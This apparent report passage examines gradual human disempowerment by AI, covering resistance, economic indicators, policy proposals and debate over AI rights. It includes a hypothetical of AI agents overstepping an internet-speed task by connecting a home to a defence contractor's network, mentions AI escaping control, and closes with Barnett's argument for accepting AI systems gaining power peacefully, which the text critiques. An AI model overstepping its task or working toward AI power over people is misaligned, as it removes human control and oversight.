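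This second argument could also work in people's favour. Tenants in a large city rarely negotiate together because it takes too many meetings, but their AI representatives might agree on common terms in minutes. Citizens already have more votes than any company, so easier cooperation might help them more than it helps firms, which are already well organised.

The difference in strength is harder to overcome. One discussion participant proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative, and that these representatives debate in a kind of giant parliament. He accepted that the government would then have to ban stronger private systems. Kulveit also concludes that people would need something like a state that is committed to empowering them, which leads back to the shifted burden. There is little evidence about how bargaining between stronger and weaker AI systems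 turns out. Kulveit's research group began experiments on this but cut them back to almost nothing for lack of money.

### Protest and reversal

Protest plays only a small part in the scenarios discussed so far. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely, and leave out the opposite kind, in which a loss provokes people to resist. He gives two English examples: the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines from 1830. More recent protests include hunger strikes against AI companies and attempts to spoil the data that models learn from. Many of the workers AI threatens are also highly skilled, which may help them organise.

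Jedlička thinks the most important reaction to AI might come before the technology does. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. People who expect AI to displace them can also prove that prediction wrong by acting in time to stop it. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect the development of AI. He imagines two hostile camps, people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

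He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, while the Chinese government keeps tight control over companies. Kulveit and colleagues predict a global, permanent loss. If even one large region kept people in charge and remained prosperous, others would have an example to copy, although military and economic competition might push that region to change.

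Jedlička slightly overstates what Kulveit and colleagues leave out. They do consider people using the state and culture to defend their economic position, and explain why they expect this to fail. Jedlička himself notes that they mention revolt and assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. The two sides disagree mainly about how strong the resistance would be.

Jedlička's examples don't settle whether resistance to AI would succeed, and he doesn't estimate how likely that is. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made some machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing rioters had more success. Hundreds of them were transported to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whom Jedlička cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen those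 in power for decades, and that people might not be as lucky against AI as they have been with earlier technologies.

### Why people might not unite in time

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) offers an explanation for weak resistance. It distinguishes current victims, such as some illustrators, actors and writers who have already lost work to AI, from future victims, who still have their jobs and prefer to wait and see. Many digital artists waited in 2022, when AI images still had obvious flaws. A year later, the images were good enough to cost many artists their income.

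Their model has two sides. A "pro-human movement" wants to restrict AI to uses that help people rather than replace them, and an "AI replacement movement" wants no such restrictions. The first is split into m groups and the second into n. They fight a series of battles. The pro-human movement wins overall once it has won n more battles than it has lost, and it is defeated once it has lost m more than it has won. If the other side has s times its total strength, its chance of winning each battle is n/(n + sm), and its chance of overall victory is

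q = (1 − x^m)/(1 − x^(m+n)), where x = sm/n (and x is not 1)

Splitting up lets a movement survive more defeats but makes each of its groups weaker. With an opponent split into ten groups, the formula gives these chances of victory:

| Groups in the pro-human movement | Opponent equally strong | Opponent four times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 96% | 39% |
| 3 | 97% | 8% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.1% |

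Some division does a pro-human movement no harm against an equal opponent, but complete unity is best against a much stronger one. A united movement would win 60% of the time if the stronger side were divided, but only 20% of the time if that side were united too.

Members of the pro-human movement then decide whether to unite. Each would have to pay a cost c now, and any member can veto the plan. If the movement wins, each member receives a benefit b in every later period, which they discount at a rate r. A member agrees only if

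(increase in q) × b/(e^r − 1) > c

Suppose two groups facing the stronger opponent could raise their chance of victory from 39% to 60% by merging. A patient member, with a discount rate of r = 0.05, agrees to merge if the benefit in each period is at least about a quarter of the cost. An impatient member, with r = 0.5, agrees only if the benefit is at least about three times the cost.

Impatience is one of five reasons to hold back. Members may also underestimate the harm AI will do them, or expect to gain from it. Others believe the AI side can't be beaten, or is so weak that it will lose without their help. An industry that wants to divide its critics can encourage any of these beliefs. Park and Tegmark cite the historical example of Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter group that packaging companies founded. Its advertisements blamed individuals for waste, which split people who wanted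 to clean up litter from those who wanted less packaging.

The model explains why people hesitate better than it predicts whether they will fail. Nobody can measure the strength of either side, and real movements rarely need every member's consent to form an alliance. Some have won without much help from people who would be harmed later. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. The strike hurt the studios because they still needed human scripts. Workers who wait until AI can do their jobs may find more allies, but they will have much less to gain from refusing to work.

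## Which early signs can be measured, and what do they show?

People who want to prevent a loss of influence have to notice it while they still have leverage. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking it with separate indicators for the economy, culture and the state. The table lists their main proposals, along with the share of tax that comes from labour and Trammell's test of whether machines can make more machines without workers.

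| Indicator | What it measures | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | How much of output goes to workers | 53.0% in American business, a record low |
| Self-replicating capital | Whether machines can make machines without labour | Flat |
| AI's share of output | How much income AI earns | No official figure |
| Unreviewed decisions and spending | How much firms leave to AI | No regular figure |
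| Labour's share of tax | How far governments depend on workers | Roughly half in rich countries |
| Complexity of law | Whether people can follow the law unaided | Over 180,000 pages of US federal regulations |
| AI-made content | How much of what people read, watch and hear comes from AI | 1–3% of streams on one music service |

### The labour share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the American labour share at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. On this measure, Kulveit and colleagues' description of a steady share of about 60% is out of date. But the decline began long before today's AI. Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve official, said in a speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls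 to record low* (2026).

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also doubts that AI explains the recent lows in workers' share of income. He thinks the productivity gains behind them came mostly from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

Tariffs can lower the official labour share without changing how workers and owners divide their income. Suppose businesses produce $100 of output, pay $5 in customs duties and similar taxes, and give workers 60% of the remaining $95. Workers receive $57, so the official labour share is 57%. If the taxes rise to $7 and workers still get 60% of the rest, the official share drops to 55.8%. The economist Joel Prakken excludes these taxes from output in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). On his measure, the labour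 share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but had not fallen further by early 2026. Prakken expects AI agents to eventually lower it, and considers such a fall the surest sign that firms are adopting them.

Revisions can also be as large as the changes that make the news. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.8%, a record low at the time. The later figure of 53.0% was also a record low, but only because the bureau had revised the 52.8% upwards.

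A broader measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy, including rents and the earnings of the self-employed. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which it averages below 50%.

Wages can grow while the labour share falls, as Autor and Kausik argue, so a record low doesn't mean that workers are getting poorer. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.1%. A rising share can also be a bad sign, because profits often fall faster than wages in a recession.

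### Is capital starting to reproduce itself?

Owners of oilfields, brands and office buildings all receive capital income, but their businesses still need workers somewhere in the supply chain. Trammell's test therefore measures capital's share of a product's price across the whole chain. Suppose a computer sells for $1,000. The company that assembles it spends $400 on chips and $300 on wages, which leaves $300 for its owners. The chip maker pays $100 in wages and has $300 left for its owners. Capital receives $600 of the $1,000, so its share is 60%. If this share reached 100% for the machines that make machines, capital could reproduce itself without any labour.

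*Tracking the economic singularity*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab project that Trammell works on, follows this measure for electronics and for whichever industry scores highest. In July 2026 the electronics figure was flat or falling slightly, and the highest figure for any industry was flat and below its peak from earlier this century. This is good evidence that no industry is yet close to running without people.

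It is weaker evidence about how soon that could change. A few bottleneck tasks can keep a large part of the income going to workers, so the measure could stay flat for years and then rise suddenly once machines can do those tasks too. It could also rise without any automation, for example if a chip maker with little competition doubled its profit margin.

The project tracks 12 indicators, mostly to detect explosive economic growth. It rates six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation, two as strong evidence and none as decisive. The strong evidence comes from capital's share of income across the whole economy and the share of business assets made up of software and research.

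The researchers simulate how each indicator might have behaved if its earlier trend had stopped in 2010. They call the evidence "strong" if the latest reading is higher than at least 95% of the simulations. An indicator that kept rising at its old pace could pass this test, so a "strong" rating doesn't necessarily mean that the rise has sped up. The lab describes both of the strong indicators as continuing long upward trends.

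### Why AI's share of output is hard to measure

National accounts have no separate entry for AI. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI is counted under broader categories such as software and computing equipment. If a bank buys its own servers, statisticians count them as investment. If it rents the same computing power from a cloud company, they may count the bill as an everyday expense, and the income appears in the software industry instead of in banking. A few AI developers also make most of the investment, so the totals are a poor measure of how far AI has spread through the rest of the economy.

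Bontadini and colleagues suggest estimating how much income goes to AI capital, meaning software, data and computing power together. But a small share would not prove that AI is unimportant. In the simplest version of their model, if the price of AI halves relative to wages, the ratio of AI income to labour income changes by a factor of

2^(σ − 1)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. If σ is 2, the ratio doubles. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls by 29%, although firms now use about 41% more AI per worker. AI could therefore spread through the economy while its share of income shrinks.

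Spending on data centres is a rough measure of AI's weight in the economy. The five largest cloud companies invested about $380 billion in 2025, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* cites an estimate of $755 billion for 2026. These figures don't measure what AI produces. Much of the equipment comes from abroad. Roytburg reports that American net imports of the large computers used for AI had reached an annual rate of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion in 2023. An imported server raises investment and imports by the same amount, so buying it adds nothing to American output.

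### Are young people losing jobs to AI?

Payroll records provide the most detailed evidence on jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could do.

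Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. This gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

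Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the researchers find no sign of widespread job losses.

The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Jobs more and less exposed to AI had already diverged somewhat around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The sample also has too many large firms and leaves out firms that closed. Iscenko and Millet (2026) criticised an earlier version of the study, which reported a 16% decline, and argued that it was a mistake to read the decline as an early effect of AI.

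Even so, AI probably explains part of the gap. The gap persists when technology firms are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is also concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in jobs where people mostly use AI to assist their own work.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but saw no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Young people in Canada were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was at least partly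 responsible.

Even a modest fall in junior hiring could matter later, because it would leave fewer experienced people to check what AI produces.

### The same number can mean help or displacement

Suppose AI lets a bookkeeper handle twice as many clients, and the price of bookkeeping falls. Firms need 50% more bookkeepers if customers want three times as much bookkeeping, but 25% fewer if customers want only 1.5 times as much. AI does the same share of the work either way, so that share alone can't show whether AI is helping bookkeepers or replacing them.

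Adoption figures also don't show how much businesses let AI decide. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60% do. But a shop that uses AI to write its adverts counts the same as one that lets AI choose its suppliers and set its prices. The survey also counts businesses rather than workers, and most businesses are small.

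Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries and published their report in April 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), workers were spending more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The researchers found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required.

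Supervision could mean that people still make the important decisions, or that they approve whatever the system proposes. The same article cites a 2026 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who warn that people may pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking for their approval.

If reviewers rarely reject an AI's proposals, they may have stopped checking carefully, or the AI may usually be right. Airports test their baggage screeners more directly, by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans and recording how many the screeners find. A bank could test its loan reviewers the same way, by hiding a few obviously bad loans among those its AI recommends. There appears to be no regular public record of such tests for people who review AI's work, or of how much money companies let AI spend without review.

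### Taxes, laws and votes

Personal income tax and social security contributions bring in roughly half of tax revenue in rich countries. A fall in this share would suggest that governments were becoming less dependent on workers. But the share could stay level even as this happened, because personal income tax also covers dividends and other investment income, and the owners of AI companies could pay much more of it while workers paid less. The share also excludes sales taxes, which people pay mostly out of their wages.

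Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation to gauge how well people can understand it. But American federal regulations grew from about 23,000 pages in 1960 to more than 180,000 around 2020, so further growth wouldn't necessarily be due to AI. Length is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a long tax code with clear examples may be easier to follow than a short one. And a citizen with a good AI assistant may understand the law better than before.

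Researchers also want to know whether voting still changes what governments do. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure this using almost 1,800 policy questions from American surveys between 1981 and 2002. They found that ordinary citizens' views had almost no independent effect on policy after allowing for the views of the rich and of organised interest groups. Critics replied that ordinary and rich Americans agree on most questions, so ordinary people often get what they want. To suggest that AI is weakening voters' influence, a similar study today would need to show that it had fallen since then, because Gilens and Page found it was already low before AI could have been the cause.

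### AI-made music and other content

The music streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. But these tracks made up only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, typically because bots play tracks to collect royalties. If that were still true, people listening to AI-generated tracks could account for as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

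Streams are a better measure of what people choose to hear than uploads, which reflect how easy it is to make music with AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring widely consumed content. But the streaming figure also partly reflects Deezer's decisions to label these tracks and not recommend them. Another service that promoted them might get a very different result. The figure also leaves out songs that people made with some help from AI, which are much harder to detect.

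AI also influences culture through private conversations. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how common and close people's relationships with AI become. Sharma and colleagues made an early attempt at this when they measured rates of emotional attachment among Claude's users.

### Why a comfortable loss might not show

If people controlled a fifth of an economy ten times as large, income and poverty figures would look better than today's. Unemployment could stay low even if few people had jobs, because statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Election turnout could also look normal.

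Ownership figures might not reveal a loss of power either. AI systems can't legally own anything, so on paper all company profits would still belong to people, directly or through funds and governments. A company whose directors always follow AI advice looks the same in the national accounts as one whose directors decide for themselves.

The labour share of income would fall if people lost power to AI, but it would fall just as far if they lived on dividends and still controlled their companies and governments. To tell these two societies apart, researchers would have to test whether people can change a decision when they want to. For example, they could look for cases where shareholders or voters rejected AI advice and check whether their decision held.

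### What would count for or against the argument?

No single reading would settle the question, but some would be much more informative than others:

| Evidence | Would support the argument | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share, without indirect taxes | It falls fastest in industries that use the most AI | It holds steady while AI takes over much more work |
| Capital's share along supply chains | It climbs towards 100% in the industries that make machines | It stays flat even as AI and robots spread |
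| Employment | The gap spreads to experienced workers and to total employment | Young people find equally good work elsewhere |
| Human review | Reviewers miss most planted errors | Reviewers catch them, and companies act on what they find |
| Music and other content | AI-made work succeeds without a human audience | People still decide what succeeds |
| Government | Popular policies fail more often as AI companies pay more of the tax | Voters still win against the wishes of AI companies |

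The 2026 figures that support the argument are mainly those on junior hiring. Supply chain measures are flat and AI music gets few streams, which is evidence against the process being far advanced already. These figures are much weaker evidence about whether it will happen, because no economy yet has AI that can replace people in nearly every role.

The largest gap in the data is how often AI effectively makes a company's major decisions or a ministry's policies. Governments have counted wages and jobs for generations, but they have no comparable figures on this. Even with such figures, it would be hard to know when to worry, because Kulveit and colleagues do not say how much influence AI could gain before people could no longer recover their own.

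## Which policies have been proposed, and what would each protect?

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, knows of no good solution either and thinks all the known options seem horrible. Most proposals aim lower and would protect only part of what people stand to lose:

| What it would protect | Main proposals | Who would have to agree |
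|---|---|---|
| Income | Basic income, with taxes on AI, capital, land or consumption | A national government, and others if capital can move |
| Ownership | Equal shareholdings, public funds | Lawmakers, probably against the wishes of present owners |
| The power to refuse | Personal control over compute | Governments, chip makers and data centre owners |
| Political voice | Posts reserved for people, AI representatives, faster courts | National lawmakers |
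| Time | Limits on AI's abilities or on compute | Leading AI companies and the countries they work in |

A country that adopts one of these policies may lose business to countries that don't. People may also win a policy while employers and governments still need them, but be unable to defend it once they are no longer needed.

### Basic income and the taxes to pay for it

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. No country has introduced one permanently, but trials have mostly found that it makes people better off without causing them to work much less. Its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it.

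*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares possible taxes in a simple model. In this model, production requires thinking, which people or AI can supply, and physical capital, including chips and robots. Once AI can do all the thinking, the owners of physical capital end up with nearly all income, because software is easy to copy but chips and robots still take time to build. A tax on AI software, such as a charge for each piece of text a model processes, would raise money at first but very little in the long run. This conclusion is weaker if a few companies keep the best models to themselves, because they could then charge high prices for much longer.

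A tax on physical capital would still raise money if all income came from capital. Suppose that income averages $100,000 per family, but one family owns no capital and another receives $1 million a year. If the government takes half of all capital income and divides it equally, the first family gets $50,000 and the second ends up with $550,000. But the second family would still own the same shares and have the same shareholder votes.

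Land is easier to tax because nobody can move it abroad, but natural resources earn less than 5% of income. Even taxing all of that income away would not cover what rich countries now spend on public pensions. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, favour consumption taxes during the transition, because a constant rate doesn't discourage investment. They expect these taxes to raise too little if AI systems later use much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. A 20% consumption tax raises 12% of output if people consume 60% of it, but only 1% if they consume 5%.

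*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) studies the period when AI can do some jobs but not others. Its model has three groups of workers: those AI can replace (such as translators), those who build AI (such as machine learning engineers), and everyone else (such as nurses). As AI improves in the model, replaceable workers' pay falls, nurses' pay grows as fast as the economy, and builders' pay grows faster. The government can make sure nobody is worse off than before AI by taxing the builders and paying the replaceable workers.

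The right tax rate depends on the goal. The table applies the model to an economy with equal numbers of each kind of worker, all of whom earned the same before AI. It assumes that builders' wages make up 90% of the cost of making AI.

| Builders' pay, relative to replaceable workers' | Replaceable workers' pay, compared with before | Tax on builders to restore the old incomes | Tax on builders to share the gains equally |
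|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 69% | 22% | 25% |
| 6 times | 36% | 29% | 42% |
| 18 times | 18% | 25% | 47% |

If the goal is only to restore the old incomes, the tax rate eventually falls, because builders earn so much that a smaller share of their pay is enough. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax rate that keeps rising.

Jackson and Kanik also consider a single company that controls all AI. At first, its profits would grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it replaced, so a tax on profits would not raise enough to compensate those workers until later. These results apply only to the transition, because the model always leaves some jobs that AI can't do. Builders in the model also can't avoid the tax by emigrating or working less.

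Competition would undermine these taxes mainly because companies and investors can move, so most economists who propose them want countries to coordinate. As Growiec and colleagues note, a country acting alone could still base a company's contribution on its sales there, since a company can move its headquarters more easily than its customers.

Some AI companies say they would accept higher taxes. An April 2026 paper from OpenAI suggested relying more on taxes on capital gains and company profits. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), critics saw the paper's proposals as a cover for avoiding regulation. A company can also support a tax before it owes much and lobby against it later.

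A basic income could lose most of its value relative to capital income without anyone abolishing it. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their own income. If capital income grows by 8% a year and the payment by 3%, the payment loses about three quarters of its relative value in 30 years. Recipients would still be more than twice as rich as at the start, so their disempowerment would be relative rather than absolute.

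### Giving everyone a share

Universal basic capital would give everyone an equal holding in the economy instead of a payment. In the example of the two families, putting half of all capital into equal holdings would produce the same incomes as the 50% tax. But the poorer family would own its shares, and its income would automatically grow with the capital stock. To take this away, a later government would have to confiscate property, which is usually harder than cutting a payment.

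Growiec and colleagues stress that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many soon sold theirs cheaply, and a few owners ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on sales would prevent this, but people who can't sell their shares also can't leave a badly run company or raise money in an emergency. Like investors in index funds today, they would also have little reason to study each company before voting.

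*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) suggests a public fund that owns part of highly automated companies and must pay a set percentage to citizens. The fund would spare people from managing shares, but officials would probably cast its votes. It would also make the government less dependent on taxpayers, as oil revenue does. The required payments would limit that problem as long as the government couldn't easily change the percentage.

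In either case, someone has to give up the capital. The government could require large companies to hand over some of their shares, which investors would resist, or buy shares with taxpayers' money. Buying early would be cheaper if the market underestimates AI, but not if share prices already reflect expectations of enormous profits. Korinek and Lockwood describe shares as insurance under this uncertainty, because they pay a lot if AI makes its owners very rich and little if it doesn't.

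### A way to withhold something

Another proposal would give every citizen a digital key to a share of computing power that only that person could switch on or rent out. People could then withhold something companies need, much as workers do when they strike. A basic income would not give them this leverage, because they could refuse only the money.

Withholding a single key would make no difference, so people would have to organise. Those who lived on the rent from their keys couldn't hold out for long without something like a union's strike fund. Companies could respond by building data centres in countries without keys.

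The keys would have to cover a fixed share of all new chips, because if total compute doubled every year, a tenth of today's supply would be only about one ten-thousandth of the supply in ten years. Chip makers could probably build in the locks, but stopping a government from overriding them would be difficult. Any authority that can replace a lost key can probably also cancel a key. If no authority could cancel keys, this might be the only economic policy here that gave people new leverage after they stopped working.

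### Keeping people in charge of decisions

Drago and Laine doubt that laws alone can protect people whose work nobody needs. They propose combining stronger democracy with technology that keeps people useful. They favour AI tools that need a human user over agents that work alone. They also favour cheap models that people can adapt to their own knowledge and run on their own computers. Later, each person might have AI agents that earn money for them and rely on their judgment. The state would tax that person's income rather than the agents.

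Spreading powerful AI would also make it easier to misuse. Drago and Laine therefore want governments to fund urgent work on defences against pandemics, hacking and AI systems that escape control. They model this on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. They fear that after a major disaster, frightened governments would put all AI under central control, leaving everyone else with little power.

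They accept that people can't stay economically useful forever, but hope to gain at least a few years for people to pass laws and for more of them to acquire capital. Competition works against this, because companies will prefer AI agents working alone once human users only slow the work down. The delay may also be shorter than they expected in April 2025, because AI agents already carry out long software tasks with little supervision.

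Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards and holding top executive posts. This would disrupt little today, because AI systems hold no such posts. A country could enforce the ban on foreign companies by making it a condition of selling there. But the ban would protect people's formal authority better than their judgment, since a human director can approve whatever an AI system recommends.

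Laws that require people to make certain decisions have the same weakness, and they cost more to carry out as AI gets faster. If an AI system settles 10,000 benefit claims an hour and an official can properly review six, reviewing every claim would take about 1,700 officials. Reviewing a random 1% would take 17, who could still spot a systematic mistake like the one in Robodebt. They would miss most individual errors, and they would need the authority to stop the system.

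Drago and Laine also want faster courts and legislatures. If a government uses AI to issue new orders every week but courts take two years to hear a challenge, the courts can't do much to restrain it. But faster decisions leave less time for public debate, and judges might need to rely on AI to keep up.

AI could also tell lawmakers what voters want in much more detail than opinion polls do, and help citizens find out who has lobbied for a bill. Drago and Laine support AI representatives for this purpose, although Kulveit doubts that these could match the AI of large organisations. Politicians who know what voters want don't have to act on it, so these measures would help most while voters can still remove a government that ignores them.

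### Should AI systems have legal rights?

Some legal scholars would give AI systems certain rights. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that an AI system with property and enforceable contracts could pursue its goals by trading with people. It would then have something to lose and less reason to attack them.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which people would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI agent would need a digital certificate to act for it, and a public registry could record limits on what each agent may do, such as a $10,000 spending cap. The law would eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to work through A-corps.

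A-corps, which would have human owners and AI managers, are meant to make someone answerable for harm. In one example, a user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their household's internet connection. Agents from several companies work on this together, and one of them connects the house to a defence contractor's network. By the time the police arrive, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one was responsible. With A-corps, a court could trace the action to a human owner and seize the A-corp's money or compute. An AI manager would then have a reason to obey the law whatever its goals were, because it would need these resources to achieve them.

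The proposal might also speed up gradual disempowerment by helping AI systems control more of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps to support people who lose their jobs. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical sectors, or allow only those with a good record to grow large. These safeguards all rely on the state, so they work only if voters keep enough influence over it to get such laws passed and enforced.

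It also matters whether AI systems can keep anything for themselves. The owners of an A-corp could take all its profits, but Arbel and colleagues point out that owners might let the AI managers use some of its assets as a kind of salary. Suppose capital earns 10% a year, AI managers keep 5% of people's returns, and people reinvest half of what remains. AI systems that started with no capital and reinvested everything they earned would own more than half of all capital after about 50 years.

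A ban on such salaries would prevent this, but it would also remove much of the incentive that Salib and Goldstein rely on. Giving AI systems votes would be even riskier than giving them property. An AI system can be copied in seconds, so if every copy could vote, people could quickly become a minority of voters.

### Limits on capability and compute

Other proposals would give people more time. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

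Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had been more doubtful about stopping in 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, they argued that preventing superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. But they already suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI's abilities grow, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

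Any limit needs a reliable measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

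Even with a perfect measure, limits set above human ability would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because companies would still replace people with AI that did the same work more cheaply. A limit on compute would address this more directly. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Thomas Larsen and others, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), in which countries cap the production of computing capacity and robots. Companies would bid for tradable permits, and citizens would receive the revenue.

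In Restrepo's model, using his lower estimate of the brain's computing power, capping total compute at 8 × 10^25 operations per second would keep the upper limit on labour's share of income at 50%, but growth would be much slower. Any country outside an agreement to cap compute could build more, so its members would need to inspect one another's data centres and persuade or pressure other countries to join.

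The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

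The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement could cover most leading AI companies. But G20 agreements are usually not binding, and Burnham wants international principles to come before a British law on AI. An agreement's usefulness would also depend on what "control" means. A minister who can switch off an AI system has control in one sense, but this is little help if the ministry can no longer do its work without the system.

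### Why timing matters

Workers can still strike, and governments still depend heavily on their taxes. Once workers lose this leverage, people may need help from the companies or officials that a reform would weaken. Drago and Laine worry that society could recognize the prospect of full automation and then go through it within a single election cycle, before voters could respond.

People who secure legal protections early may later need only to block changes to them, which is usually easier than passing new laws. In the United States, for example, 38 of the 50 states must approve a constitutional amendment, so 13 can stop one. A right to a share of capital income would therefore be much safer in the constitution than in an annual budget, though it would still need courts and officials willing to enforce it.

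Governments can also act too early. If they wrote permanent rules now, they might tax software just before most of the income moved to chips and robots. A heavy tax on AI could delay better medicine or cheaper goods, and might prove unnecessary if people keep most of their jobs. This is a reason to start with measures that do little harm if the forecasts are wrong, such as an ownership fund or a ban on AI directors, and to prepare larger taxes in case they are needed.

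### Would a peaceful decline be bad?

All these policies assume that people should try to keep their influence. Matthew Barnett, the researcher who expects wages to eventually fall below subsistence, questioned that assumption in January 2025, in a comment on an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

Barnett argues that the decline of the aristocracy was not a bad thing, because many aristocrats stayed well off and industrialisation made most other people better off. In the same way, AI systems could gain power while people became richer by trading with them. AI systems might also be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Parents accept that their children will come to pursue their own goals, and Barnett thinks people should accept the same of AI systems if it happens peacefully and lawfully. He considers the line between biological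 and silicon minds arbitrary, and thinks it more plausible to distinguish beings by whether they can feel.

In an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he objected to using "disempowerment" for both a severe loss and a future in which people receive less than 1% of world income but live very well. He thought the second outcome was acceptable and roughly what would happen by default.

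Another forum member, Ian Turner, asked what people could offer in trade if machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they could live on their property, as many retired people do. He added that everyone else combined could easily overpower any one person today, but the law still protects individuals. Turner doubted that human laws could bind superintelligent AI, and asked whether chimpanzees could have made a law to keep people out of their habitat. He also said that if AI systems earned higher returns than people, they would eventually own nearly everything.

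Barnett's comparison with retired people leaves out that retirees can vote and that younger workers expect to need the same protection later. The comparison with chimpanzees is also imperfect, because chimpanzees did not design humans or write humans' first laws. People might be able to build AI systems that respect human property, but this would require preparation that Barnett's argument could discourage.

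The moral part of his argument is stronger, but it depends on whether AI systems can feel or have interests that matter, which nobody knows. If they can't, people would have given up most of the world's resources for no one's benefit. If they can, denying them rights for decades could wrong an enormous number of beings. But people who keep their influence could still share it later, and they could not correct a mistake once they had lost it permanently.
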